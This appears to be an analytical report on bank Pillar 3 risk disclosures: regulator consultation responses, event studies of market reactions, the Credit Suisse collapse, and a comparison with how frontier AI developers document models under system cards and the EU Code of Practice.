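Besides UK Finance and GARP, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), the Institute of International Finance (IIF) and the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) replied jointly. All three have large banks as members.

| Respondent | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| UK Finance | Opposes the proposal and urges the British regulator not to adopt it | Its members would pay to produce the data |
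| GARP | Supports the proposal and wants more templates and a record of revisions | It runs a Pillar 3 database and would spend less on collecting data |
| GFMA, IIF and ISDA | Support the aim and a phased approach, provided that countries implement it consistently | Their members operate in many countries and could face several versions of the rules |

Cheaper data would help GARP's database, but the Committee is also considering a free global database that could compete with it. GARP supports the free database too, and suggests starting with the banks that regulators already assess for global importance.

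UK Finance and the three associations disagree about whether the project is worthwhile, but both worry about cost. The associations warn that reporting becomes fragmented and needlessly expensive when countries and firms interpret the rules differently. A bank with subsidiaries in London, Frankfurt and New York might have to produce three sets of files from the same data. That risk is as much a reason to adopt a single standard as to oppose a new one.

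#### Few templates and flexible formats

UK Finance says that most users concentrate on a few important tables. It expects many of the 60 templates to receive little or no public use, even in machine-readable form, and says that users made the same point on the February calls. If that is right, the Committee could get much of the benefit by starting with a shorter list. But UK Finance does not name the popular templates, and specialists may need an obscure one when a bank has an unusual problem.

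It also points out that 36 of the 67 templates with figures have a flexible format, so banks may fill them in differently whatever the file type. The seven templates without a prescribed layout are probably among these 36. If so, 29 of the 60 templates definitely in scope are flexible. Some flexible templates still list most of the required items, and a program could compare those. For the rest, a machine-readable file would speed up collection, but an analyst would still have to decide which rows correspond.

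#### Differences in definition

Several data users told the Committee that their main difficulty in comparing banks was countries' different definitions of the same item, not the work of matching fields in different PDFs. UK Finance reasonably concludes that the new format could leave this problem unsolved.

The objection gives good reason to doubt that machine-readable files would make banks comparable. It is a weaker argument against publishing the files, because they would still reduce the work of collecting figures, which some users say they need. Easier access could also lead to more bad comparisons, since someone who downloads liquidity ratios for 100 banks is less likely to notice a footnote than someone who opens each report. UK Finance makes a similar point about the explanatory text, which would remain in the PDFs.

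#### AI tools as an alternative

UK Finance argues that AI models will make the requirement unnecessary before it takes effect. Writing in March 2026, it cites GPT 5.3 and Claude 4.6, then recent releases, as evidence that AI systems will soon take data directly from ordinary reports. The agencies' experience partly supports this. They said AI tools could not yet produce reliable analysis unaided, but UK Finance says that tools combined with conventional programming already extract figures with high accuracy.

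The forecast is plausible for finding a number in a table. AI tools might even handle differences in definition better than a simple data file does, because they can read the footnotes. The Committee accepts a version of this argument for text, where it thinks extra structure would add little to what existing tools can do.

If a bank publishes a number with a tag in an official file, the bank is responsible for both. If an investor's AI tool assigns the number to the wrong row, the mistake is the investor's problem, and another investor with a different tool may get a different answer, so each has to check the results separately. UK Finance reports the Committee's own concern that AI tools cannot guarantee comparability in the way a taxonomy can. Better extraction will shrink the official file's advantage for figures but not remove it, and it is hard to judge now whether that advantage will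 be worth the cost in 2029.

#### Cost and responsibility for errors

UK Finance expects implementation, maintenance and data controls to cost larger banks "likely millions of pounds sterling", but does not break down the estimate. GARP says it put considerable effort into its database but does not give a cost, so the responses do not allow a proper comparison of costs and benefits.

UK Finance complains that banks, which typically finish their templates in Excel, would then have to generate XBRL files from them and correct any discrepancies by hand. Banks now make late changes by editing the typeset PDF directly, and UK Finance worries that a machine-readable system would make such changes harder. Editing the PDF is more convenient, but it can leave the published figure different from the one in the bank's own spreadsheet. A system that made staff correct the source data would reduce that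 risk.

It is unclear who would vouch for the new files. A bank's board currently signs off the PDF, and UK Finance asks how the board could give the same assurance for a large dataset, which version would count if the two differed, and whether the bank might face a penalty. The Committee needs to answer these questions. GARP agrees with the Committee that banks should remain responsible for accuracy and provide an email address for reporting errors. It also wants a time stamp on every file and a quarterly list of revised figures, so that users can find corrections without comparing the whole dataset.

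UK Finance concedes that the new format would have some benefits for banks. It expects stricter validation to improve the quality of disclosures, and banks to receive fewer individual requests for data. It also expects automation to save money once the systems are mature, but thinks the project would still be a net cost.

### The European data hub

The European Union has gone further than the Basel proposal. The EBA's Pillar 3 data hub, live since January 2026, collects banks' disclosures in one place. According to UK Finance, the EBA said on the February call that it also planned to introduce an interface in 2026 through which programs could request the data directly. Many of UK Finance's international members already prepare Pillar 3 files for their EU businesses in XBRL-CSV, which combines the two formats. They prefer it to the other options, which would require new tools and more testing.

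In June 2026, the EBA set out a plan to produce small banks' disclosures from data they already report to supervisors. Much of the information in Pillar 3 comes from these supervisory reports, and the EBA has published guidance that links the two. Under the plan, small banks would no longer need to prepare the same figures twice. This could save a great deal of work in a country such as Poland, where nearly all the banks subject to Pillar 3 are small and simple.

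The plan would also prevent mismatches between published figures and supervisory returns, like those the ECB finds in its annual comparison, because the published figures would come from the returns. But an error in a return would then appear in the public disclosure too, and comparing the two would no longer reveal it. Supervisory returns consist mainly of figures, so they are a poor source for the explanations that should accompany the templates.

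UK Finance is opposed, but it recommends a similar model if Britain goes ahead. The PRA already plans to collect more detailed, reusable data instead of using fixed reporting forms. UK Finance would like the PRA to generate the Pillar 3 files from those data and publish them centrally. Banks would avoid much of the expense of building their own systems, though the PRA would take on some of it.

### The state of the proposal

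The Committee has not announced a final standard. At its meeting on 19–20 May 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) discussed the responses and promised an update later in the year on finalising the work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Committee's November meeting, covers cryptoassets, liquidity and several technical amendments but does not mention machine-readable disclosure. The Committee may have discussed it without reaching a decision that the firm thought worth reporting.

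Any delay would affect the 2029 start. UK Finance considers that date technically feasible if the Committee publishes the standard by the end of 2026 and national regulators adopt it within another six months, which would leave banks 18 months to prepare. Its members expect to need about three months for development and testing once they have the final taxonomy, so they could absorb some delay. But UK Finance doubts there will be enough specialists and software suppliers between 2027 and 2029, because they will also be working on new capital, climate and cryptoasset rules.

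## Whether analysts and market prices respond

A bank's share and bond prices should move soon after it publishes a Pillar 3 report if the report contains news about the bank's risk and investors read it or get its figures from a rating agency. Studies that looked for these movements have had mixed results. Australian banks' share prices responded to quarterly reports, European banks' share prices did not respond to annual ones, and a study of large banks' bonds found no effect.

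### How an event study works

Researchers usually use an event study to test whether prices respond to a piece of information. They measure the price change from shortly before investors receive it to shortly after, then subtract the change that would probably have happened anyway. The remainder is called the abnormal return.

Dasgupta (2021) applied the method to bank bonds in *Mandatory disclosures*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield. The figures below are invented, but the steps follow the thesis.

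| Step | Bank's bond | Benchmark bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Price two trading days before the report | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Price two trading days after the report | 99.40 | 99.80 |
| Raw return | −0.6% | −0.2% |
| Standard deviation of returns at other times | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Standardised return (raw return ÷ standard deviation) | −1.5 | −1.0 |

The abnormal return is −1.5 − (−1.0) = −0.5, so the bond fell by half a standard deviation more than the market's movement would explain. For a single bond that means nothing, because bonds often move that much. Over many reports, random movements should cancel out, so an average clearly different from zero suggests that the reports contained news.

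Standardising matters because the prices of long-dated and low-rated bonds move much more than those of short-dated and safe ones. Without it, a few volatile bonds can dominate the results and hide a real effect. Dasgupta estimated each bond's usual volatility from its prices in the 45 days before and after the report, leaving out the days closest to it. None of the earlier bond studies that the thesis reviews had included a standardising step.

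The researcher also has to choose how many days to include. A short window keeps out unrelated news, but many bonds do not trade every day, so a window of one day on either side of the report excludes many of them. Dasgupta used two days on either side and averaged the returns available within that window. For example, if a bond traded on both days before the report but only on the first day after it, Dasgupta averaged two returns, one measured from each of the earlier days.

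Event studies can measure how markets react to a new rule as well as to a report. *Market reactions to the Basel reforms* (Krettek, 2025) examined how the post-crisis rules affected the shareholders and creditors of EU and US banks. A reaction to a rule may show that investors expect it to make banks safer or less profitable, but it does not show whether they will read the reports that the rule requires.

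### Why Pillar 3 reports are hard to test

An event study works best when one piece of news arrives alone, at a known time. Pillar 3 reports rarely arrive alone, because the Basel standard ties their publication to that of the bank's financial results. A bank may therefore announce its profit, dividend and risk figures on the same morning. If its share price then falls by 3%, researchers can't tell how much of the fall was due to any one figure in a Pillar 3 template.

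Publishing the Pillar 3 report after the results announcement separates the two events, but banks usually give their CET1 ratio in the announcement. By the time the full report appears, investors already know its most important number, so only the details can surprise them.

Prices respond to the difference between what a bank discloses and what investors expected, so a newly published figure may not be news to them. If a bank's CET1 ratio falls from 14.5% to 14.0% when analysts had forecast 13.8%, its share price may well rise. A researcher who classed the report as bad news would wrongly conclude that investors had misread or ignored it.

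Good and bad news can also cancel out. Suppose half the reports in a sample raise bond prices by 1% and the other half lower them by 1%. Every report has a large effect, but the average effect is zero. Researchers can avoid this by sorting the reports into good and bad news first, or by measuring the size of the price movements regardless of direction.

### Share prices and analysts' forecasts

Australia was a better place than Europe to test whether share prices respond to Pillar 3 reports, because Australian banks published them every quarter, independently of their annual reports. Most European banks published theirs once a year, after the annual report. Dasgupta, Parwada, Ruenzi and Sahgal (2013) found that investors in Australian banks used the more frequent reports. Share prices responded positively when a report showed an increase in capital and negatively when it showed a decline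 in credit quality. Share prices did not react to the European reports.

Investors in the Australian banks paid attention to total credit exposure but ignored changes in RWA. This is awkward for Pillar 3 because many of its templates concern RWA. Investors may distrust figures that depend on a bank's own models, or they may find the changes ambiguous. HSBC's CR8 shows RWA rising because the bank lent more and falling because it changed its methods, and neither movement is plainly good or bad for shareholders. Without a breakdown of the causes, investors would find it hard to trade on a change in total RWA even if they trusted the figure.

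Researchers have also looked for an effect in how easily bank shares trade. Dealers buy shares at a lower price than they sell them, and the gap is called the bid-ask spread. They widen it when they fear that the other side knows more than they do, so a narrower spread suggests that information has become more evenly distributed. *The Impact of Pillar 3 Disclosures on Asymmetric Information and Liquidity* (Parwada, Lau and Ruenzi, 2015) examined the 54 largest banks in Australia, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa and the UK. After Pillar 3 reporting began, spreads narrowed in four of the six countries, but not in Singapore or South Africa.

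This method has an advantage for studying Pillar 3 because it does not depend on the exact publication date. But a comparison of the periods before and after a rule also captures everything else that changed at the same time, and bank shares were volatile in the years around the introduction of Pillar 3. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary. Bischof and colleagues also found that bank shares became easier to trade, and their design is better because they could compare countries with different supervisors.

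Share analysts are supposed to know more about a bank than ordinary investors do, and disclosure could either help them or make them less necessary. *Information effects of the Basel bank capital and risk pillar 3 disclosures* (Niessen-Ruenzi, Parwada and Ruenzi, 2015) found evidence of both effects in Australia. After Pillar 3 reporting began, analysts' forecasts became more accurate, apparently because analysts now had information that only banks and regulators had seen before. But share prices moved less when analysts published their forecasts.

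The two findings are consistent with each other if investors were reading the same reports as analysts. An analyst who works out from a public table that a bank's bad loans are rising will make a better forecast, but the forecast will surprise fewer people because some investors will have worked it out too. Alternatively, profits could have become easier to predict, which would make forecasts more accurate and share prices less responsive to them.

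Sabiwalsky (2012), whose work Dasgupta also summarises, used Pillar 3 figures to forecast how much individual banks' share prices would fluctuate. The figures ranked banks by risk better than chance, but they did not improve forecasts of the size of the fluctuations. Similarly, the Basel Committee found in 2013 that banks agree on which borrowers are riskier but disagree on how risky they are.

The other study, *An empirical analysis of the usefulness of the Basel II Pillar 3*, a master's thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, covered 20 of the largest global banks in 2008 and 2009. Adding Pillar 3 figures did not significantly improve models of bank earnings, though 20 banks are too few to rule out a modest improvement. The disclosures were more useful for spotting banks whose key risk measures did not fit with their other figures. A rating analyst might use the reports this way, but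 this would affect a price only if the analyst found something wrong and said so.

### The bonds of large banks

Bondholders have a stronger interest in Pillar 3 than shareholders do because, like the supervisor, they care mainly about whether the bank will default. Dasgupta therefore argues that researchers should look for market discipline in bond prices, and says that earlier research on Pillar 3 concentrated on shares.

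Dasgupta started with the world's 100 largest banks and kept the 50 that published Pillar 3 data and had bonds with usable American trading records. The reports were from 2018, the first full year after the Committee's 2015 revision took effect across countries. Fifty banks reporting quarterly would have produced 200 reports, but some reported only twice a year and others lacked trading data, which left 180. Dasgupta calculated 162,612 bond returns around these reports.

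The Pillar 3 reports had no effect on bond investors. Dasgupta calls this surprising, given the stated purpose of Pillar 3 and how much information the reports contain.

There were about 900 returns for each report, but bonds from the same bank tend to move together, so the effective sample size is closer to 180. That is still enough to detect a fairly small effect. If the reports were independent, an average abnormal return of about 0.15 standard deviations would be statistically significant. For the bond in the table, that is a movement of about 0.06 on a price of 100.

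The test could detect a movement that small only if most of the reports pushed prices in the same direction. There is no reason to expect that, because in any quarter some banks become safer and others riskier. Dasgupta groups the reports by quarter and tests whether abnormal returns differ from zero, so a report that raised the price of one bank's bonds would offset a report that lowered the price of another's. The Australian study had less of this problem because it distinguished increases in capital from declines in credit quality.

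There is also some doubt about the dates. Dasgupta used the day the bank announced or published its results, whichever came first. If the Pillar 3 report came out the same day, the window contains both the report and the earnings news. Dasgupta considers this overlap a minor problem, arguing that Pillar 3 was designed for investors such as bondholders and already contains what they need from the accounts. That is optimistic, since a large unexpected loss would interest any bondholder, but the overlap is not a serious objection to a finding of no effect. A bigger concern is that if a bank published its Pillar 3 report a week after its results, the window would have closed before the report appeared.

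Finally, Dasgupta excluded perpetual bonds, which have no repayment date, because their prices are harder to compare. This leaves out additional tier 1 bonds, which are perpetual and absorb losses before a bank's other bonds do. Their holders have the best reason of any creditor to study a bank's capital ratio, so the result applies mainly to bondholders who would take losses later.

### Share values at banks that disclose more

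Disclosure might raise the value of a bank's shares without causing a visible jump on a particular day. Giner, Allini and Zampella (2020), in *The Value Relevance of Risk Disclosure*, looked for this effect in 509 annual observations of banks listed in London, Paris, Frankfurt, Madrid and Milan between 2007 and 2014. Accounting information is "value relevant" if it helps to explain the market value of a company's shares.

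They gave each bank a score based on a list of 24 items that both Pillar 3 and the accounting standard IFRS 7 require, nine of them qualitative and 15 quantitative. A bank got one point for each item it disclosed and none for each it left out, and the total was divided by 24. The average score was 0.68. They then added the score to a standard model of share prices:

Share price = a + b × earnings per share + c × book value per share + d × disclosure score + other factors

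Earnings and book value alone explained 41% of the variation in share prices, and adding other factors, such as the type of bank and the country's financial system, raised this to 51%. The disclosure score explained some of the remaining variation. Banks that disclosed more had higher share prices than their earnings and book value would predict. Quantitative items added more explanatory power than qualitative ones. Disclosures about credit and liquidity risk were statistically significant in the main tests, while those about market risk were not.

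The proportion of bad loans was significantly linked to share prices only when the model included the disclosure score. Giner and colleagues take this to mean that risk disclosures make the ordinary accounts more useful. A reader who knows how a bank defines and manages its bad loans can better interpret the figure for them. The link between disclosure and value was stronger in countries where the banking supervisor was strong relative to the securities regulator, which fits with the evidence from Bischof and colleagues on enforcement.

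The study gives only indirect support to Pillar 3. The researchers took the scores from the notes to the accounts rather than from Pillar 3 reports, because the two sets of requirements overlap. They could not separate the effects of the two sets, and without data from before 2007 they could not tell whether either had improved disclosure. The score also measures only whether an item is present, so a bank with badly wrong default estimates could score as highly as one with good estimates.

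Cause and effect could also run the other way. A healthy bank has more to gain from disclosing its risks than a troubled one, and investors will pay more for its shares whether or not they read the disclosures. The researchers controlled for earnings and bad loans, which removes some of this difference, but investors know things about a bank's health that neither figure captures.

### Tone before and after the 2015 templates

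Pillar 3 reports contain both figures and commentary that banks write in their own words. In *Is Risk Disclosure in Banks' Pillar 3 Reporting Informative?*, d'Arcy, Dong and colleagues asked whether the tone of that commentary is informative about a bank's capital. They compiled a list of 531 positive and 641 negative terms used in banking and measured how far each report's positive words outnumbered its negative ones. Their final sample had 462 pairs, each made up of a European bank's Pillar 3 report and its annual report for the same year between 2008 and 2021.

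Annual reports had a more positive tone than Pillar 3 reports, even in passages about risk. In 217 of the 462 pairs, the tone of the two reports moved in opposite directions from one year to the next. Since both reports describe the same bank in the same year, d'Arcy and colleagues suspect that some managers adjust their language to the audience.

When the tone of a bank's Pillar 3 report became more positive, its CET1 ratio tended to have risen, but the link was weak. A change in tone of one standard deviation went with a change of 0.16 percentage points in the ratio. By comparison, HSBC's ratio fell by 0.5 points in the year to June 2026. The tier 1 ratio, which uses a slightly broader measure of capital, had no significant link with tone. A shift towards more negative language did not reliably indicate that a bank's capital had fallen.

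The link between tone and capital was significant before the Basel Committee introduced its common templates in 2015, but not afterwards. Before 2015, the tone of a bank's Pillar 3 report was a worse guide to its capital if that report became more negative while the bank's annual report became more positive. This pattern, which looked like concealment, disappeared after 2015. One possible explanation is that fixed templates left managers less room to convey good news through word choice, and gave readers less reason to rely on it.

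That would count in favour of the templates, but the evidence is thin. Splitting 462 pairs into two periods leaves fewer observations in each, so a weak link could lose statistical significance by chance. Other things also changed after 2015, including bank supervision in the euro area. Among banks supervised by central banks, d'Arcy and colleagues found that a positive shift in tone in both reports still signalled rising capital after standardisation, which is some evidence against a general decline in the importance of tone.

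It is also unclear what investors would gain from analysing the tone of the commentary. The CET1 ratio appears in the same report, so they can check directly whether it has risen. Tone would be more useful if it predicted next year's ratio or if prices responded to it. The study tests neither, and suggests market reactions as a subject for further research.

### Why the results differ

The sharpest contrast is between Australian and European share prices, and it has two possible explanations. The more obvious is that the Australian reports were more frequent. A quarterly report published a few weeks after the quarter ends describes something close to the bank's present condition, while an annual report can describe a position that is several months old. The other is that the Australian reports came out separately from the annual accounts, before the same information had appeared elsewhere,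 while the European reports followed the accounts. The comparison cannot show which of these explains why investors responded to the Australian reports.

The difference matters because the current Basel standard resembles only half of the Australian arrangement. Many templates are now quarterly, but banks publish them at the same time as their results. Australia moved in this direction too. According to Banking Day's *Pillar 3 reports needed sooner*, when Australia adopted Basel III, banks had to give more detail on their capital each quarter, in time for release with their normal financial statements. The current standard from APRA, Australia's bank supervisor, dates from January 2025 and refers banks to the Basel Committee's requirements. The rules have changed so much that the early Australian results may no longer hold.

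Shares and bonds also respond differently to the same news. Suppose investors learn from a template that a strong bank's chance of defaulting within a year is 0.12%, when they had thought it was 0.10%. If bondholders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the expected annual loss rises by 0.02 × 60%, or 0.012 percentage points. On a five-year bond, that might lower a price of 100 by about 0.05, which is roughly the smallest movement that Dasgupta's test could have detected under favourable conditions. The same news could move the share price much more if it meant a smaller dividend or slower growth in lending.

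This makes it easy to understand why bondholders don't react to a healthy bank's disclosures, but market discipline is supposed to work before default becomes a real possibility.

Expected bailouts would make bondholders even less attentive. The 50 banks in Dasgupta's study were among the world's largest, which governments are least willing to let fail. Nier and Baumann (2006), which Dasgupta reviews, found that banks in 32 countries held more capital for a given level of risk if they disclosed more or relied more on uninsured funding. The effect was weaker where banks could count on generous government support.

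Bail-in was meant to change that. Akpomiemie and Ojah (2021), also in Dasgupta's review, found that bank bonds subject to the EU's bail-in rules yielded 0.13 percentage points more, and that weakly capitalised banks accounted for the difference. A bank refinancing $20 billion of bonds would pay an extra $26 million a year. So bondholders seem to charge for bail-in risk, and to charge weaker banks more, which requires some knowledge of their capital. These rules already applied in the EU in 2018, so belief in bailouts can explain only part of why Dasgupta's study found no reaction.

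The remaining explanation is that investors already knew the figures. A large bank presents its results in detail, answers analysts' questions and may give a target range for its CET1 ratio. Risk.net's *The open data revolution in banking falls short* describes Pillar 3 data as "catnip to analysts and regulators", and people who follow a bank that closely can often estimate its next ratio before the bank publishes it. Their interest is compatible with the flat bond prices, because prices move less on publication when forecasts are accurate.

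### What a missing reaction shows

The lack of a price reaction shows that the reports in the sample, taken together, did not push prices in one direction on the days tested. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that Pillar 3 reports regularly surprise the bond market. It also gives regulators some reason to explain why large banks should spend a good deal on these reports, which are usually justified on the grounds that investors need them.

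Analysts and investors may use the reports in ways that would not show up in Dasgupta's results. A rating agency may take weeks to review a bank, long after a five-day window has closed. An investor may conclude from CR6 that a bond is fairly priced and decide not to trade, which has no effect on the market price. Another may limit lending to any bank with a leverage ratio below 4%, and act on the template only once in ten years. Dasgupta's sample also came from a single year in which no very large bank failed.

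Event studies also cannot detect what banks refrain from doing. d'Arcy and colleagues cite Wilms (2014), who explained that the EBA sees Pillar 3 more as a way to deter banks than to inform investors. Managers who know that a sharp rise in bad loans will appear in a public table may lend more carefully. The table then contains no bad news, and prices do not react to it. Nier and Baumann's finding that banks that disclose more also hold more capital would fit this account.

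Regulators can cite deterrence to explain why markets don't react to disclosures, but markets wouldn't react to useless reports either. Testing for deterrence therefore requires evidence on banks' behaviour, which is mixed. Nier and Baumann measured disclosure with broad indices of what banks published before Pillar 3 existed. Araujo and Leyshon (2017), as Dasgupta reports, examined the Pillar 3 requirements one by one and found that nearly all of them either had no influence on market discipline or reduced it. Disclosures about governance and risk management seemed to weaken it significantly, perhaps because reassuring descriptions of risk committees made investors less vigilant.

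Bliss and Flannery found little sign that managers change their decisions when prices move, so a positive price reaction, like the one in Australia, would not be enough to show that disclosure influences managers.

### Credit Suisse

The event studies cover ordinary times. *Information Content and Pillar 3 Disclosures* (Dasgupta, 2023), a chapter based on the bond study, suggests that the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse seem to support its conclusion. Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, published good ratios almost until it failed, which makes it a difficult case for the templates.

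Credit Suisse had suffered years of losses and scandals, and in October 2022 rumours about its health spread on social media. Its customer deposits fell by about CHF 138 billion, more than a third of the total, in the last quarter of that year. Over the same quarter, its CET1 ratio, the main measure of its strength, rose from 12.6% to 14.1% because the bank had sold about CHF 4 billion of new shares and reduced its risk-weighted assets.

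The liquidity coverage ratio was more informative. It fell from an average of 192% in the third quarter to 144% in the fourth, and anyone who compared the two columns in KM1 could see that something serious had happened. But 144% was still far above the 100% minimum. In June 2026 HSBC reported a lower liquidity coverage ratio, 134%, and a CET1 ratio of 14.1%, the same as Credit Suisse's had been. A reader who saw only these two rows could not have distinguished Credit Suisse, three months before its collapse, from a healthy bank.

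Credit Suisse's immediate problem was withdrawals, not losses, so its capital ratio was not necessarily wrong. The liquidity ratio does address withdrawals, but banks calculate it by assuming that a set percentage of each type of deposit will leave within 30 days. If customers withdraw money faster than that, a ratio above 100% does not protect the bank.

Credit Suisse's investors reacted to news other than its Pillar 3 disclosures. In February 2023, the bank announced a loss of CHF 7.3 billion for 2022 and gave details of customer withdrawals, and its shares fell sharply. On 14 March, it disclosed material weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting in its annual report. The next day, the chairman of its largest shareholder, Saudi National Bank, ruled out buying more shares, and the price fell by about a quarter. That evening, the Swiss central bank and the supervisor, FINMA,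 said that Credit Suisse met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks. The central bank offered it emergency funding, but withdrawals continued, and on 19 March the government announced that UBS would take it over for CHF 3 billion.

The case only partly supports Dasgupta's reading. Customers and investors left despite the bank's good ratios, so by then they evidently gave the ratios little weight. But they did respond to other things the bank had published, namely the loss, the withdrawals and the admission about internal controls. The admission is particularly relevant to templates, because a ratio is only as credible as the controls used to produce it.

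Another difficulty is that even quarterly disclosure is too slow for a run. The final run took days, and the bank would not normally have published its ratios for the end of March until late April.

Holders of the bank's additional tier 1 bonds lost about CHF 16 billion when FINMA had the bonds written down to zero, although shareholders received something from UBS. Dasgupta's study left out bonds of this kind. A healthy capital ratio would have been a poor guide for their holders, who most needed to know whether the bank's customers would stay and under what conditions the authorities would cancel the bonds.

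In its December 2023 report on the Credit Suisse crisis, FINMA blamed the bank's strategy and management. It asked for the power to impose fines and for a regime that would make senior managers personally accountable. Two months earlier, the Basel Committee had published a report on the banking turmoil that treated banks' own risk management and governance as the first source of their resilience. Both reports emphasized management and governance, which are the hardest parts of a bank to record in a template's numbered cells.

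## What frontier AI developers publish and in what format

Most companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, publish long documents, usually when they release a model, and each company largely decides what goes into them. Banks similarly used their own layouts for Pillar 3 reports for years before the Basel Committee gave them common templates. Several laws and voluntary schemes now require or encourage AI developers to publish such documents, but among the main ones, only the EU's rules on training data make developers fill in a fixed form for the public.

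### System cards, safety policies and risk reports

The format began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a page or two about each machine-learning model. They suggested nine headings, including the model's intended use, its test data and ethical considerations. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, listed separate error rates by age and gender.

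That layout suits a model with one task. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan an experiment, so its developer has to choose which of many abilities and dangers to test. Some developers kept the name "model card" and others changed it to "system card". The documents also grew longer and less alike. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is about 120 pages long, while Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the month before, was six pages long.

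A system card typically describes the developer's tests, the results, the safeguards it added and its reasons for releasing the model. Safety policies apply to the whole company and define capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The UK government encouraged developers to publish these policies before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

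Readers need the policy to understand the card. If a card puts a model below the company's "high" threshold for biological risk, readers have to look up how that company defines "high", and another company may define it differently. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows what a complete policy might contain. It draws mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on California's SB 53, but no developer has to use it.

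Risk reports are newer, and Anthropic added them in the version of its safety policy that took effect in February 2026. The main argument for a periodic report is that companies publish system cards only when they release something. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer may use a model internally, for example to do AI research, in ways unconnected to any release. It recommends a standalone report at regular intervals, such as every three months. With such reports, if a company used a model internally for five months before releasing it, outsiders would learn about the risks during that time instead of afterwards. Banks must already publish their quarterly templates whether or not they have launched a new product.

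### The EU's documentation form

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice written by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they do.

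The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains a Model Documentation Form. The form has set fields, recommended word counts and boxes to tick, so it looks more like a bank template than anything in a system card does. Three columns show whether each item may go to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities or "downstream providers" (the companies that build products on the model).

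| Item | What the form asks for | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | About 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | A figure, to at least two significant digits | Yes | No | No |
| Range of parameters | One of eight bands | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses | About 200 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sources of data | Boxes to tick, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
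| Training process | About 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours | Yes | Yes | No |

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their total is a rough measure of the model's size. To protect commercial secrets, the form has developers give the exact total to the AI Office and a range to everyone else on the list. The range is less informative for the largest models, because the highest band is "more than 1 trillion" and a developer of very large models could tick it for each of them.

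The form has no column for the public, and the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the information. The AI Office receives it only on request, must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and must keep the information confidential. The form is closer to a supervisory return than to a Pillar 3 disclosure, except that banks submit their returns without waiting for a request.

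Signatories must record every item on the form but may use a different layout. They must keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market and protect the records from unintended changes. If a developer can't estimate its energy use because a cloud supplier has not provided the data, it may enter "N/A" but should say what information is missing. This resembles the Pillar 3 rule that a bank must explain an omission. Free and open-source models are generally exempt unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

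### Model reports for the AI Office

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to write a Model Report for each one, though a single report may cover several related models. They must justify in detail why they consider the risks acceptable, including the safety margins, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The rest of the report covers test results, safeguards and their limits, security, and plans for developing the model over the next six months.

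The rules on test results require the developer to explain how it ran and scored each test and how it tried to draw out the model's full ability. The developer must also compare the model's results with human results where those exist, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the developer from choosing only reassuring examples.

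The AI Office receives the report by the day the model goes on the market, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. The Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer acts in good faith and immediately supplies an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Developers must send a new version of the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each new version must come with a log of what changed and why. GARP asked for a similar record of revisions to Pillar 3 data.

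Under Measure 10.2 of the same chapter, signatories publish a summary rather than the full report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code lists what the full report must contain but doesn't provide a grid to fill in, so two complete reports could still be hard to compare.

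The code relies on outside evaluators as well as the AI Office for checking. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the rule as requiring qualified independent evaluators to assess the model unless it is already proven to be comparably safe or the developer cannot find such evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could apply often if few organisations can do the work. A developer that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in its Model Report.

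There is a reasonable case for giving regulators more information than the public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that only governments should receive commercially sensitive details of how companies develop and deploy models. Governments, independent experts and other developers would receive information on risks and safeguards, but a developer would have to share its own information to see anyone else's. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which would have both contributed and received information. The proposal could improve safety even without any public reaction, but it would do little for customers or investors who want to compare companies themselves.

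### The EU's summary of training data

The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including open-source developers, to publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template asks for general information about the model, a list of data sources, and an account of how the developer processed the data, including how it respected copyright holders' requests to opt out.

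For some entries, the developer reports only a range, as in the documentation form. The amount of text, for example, is given as less than 1 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Other entries require more detail. For data collected from the web, the developer must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from each, with a shorter list for small companies. A newspaper can check whether its site is among the main sources, but not which articles the developer used.

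The training data summary is meant largely to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data. It does not cover whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The AI Office can check that a developer has filled in the template properly, but under the Act it is not expected to examine each work in the training data.

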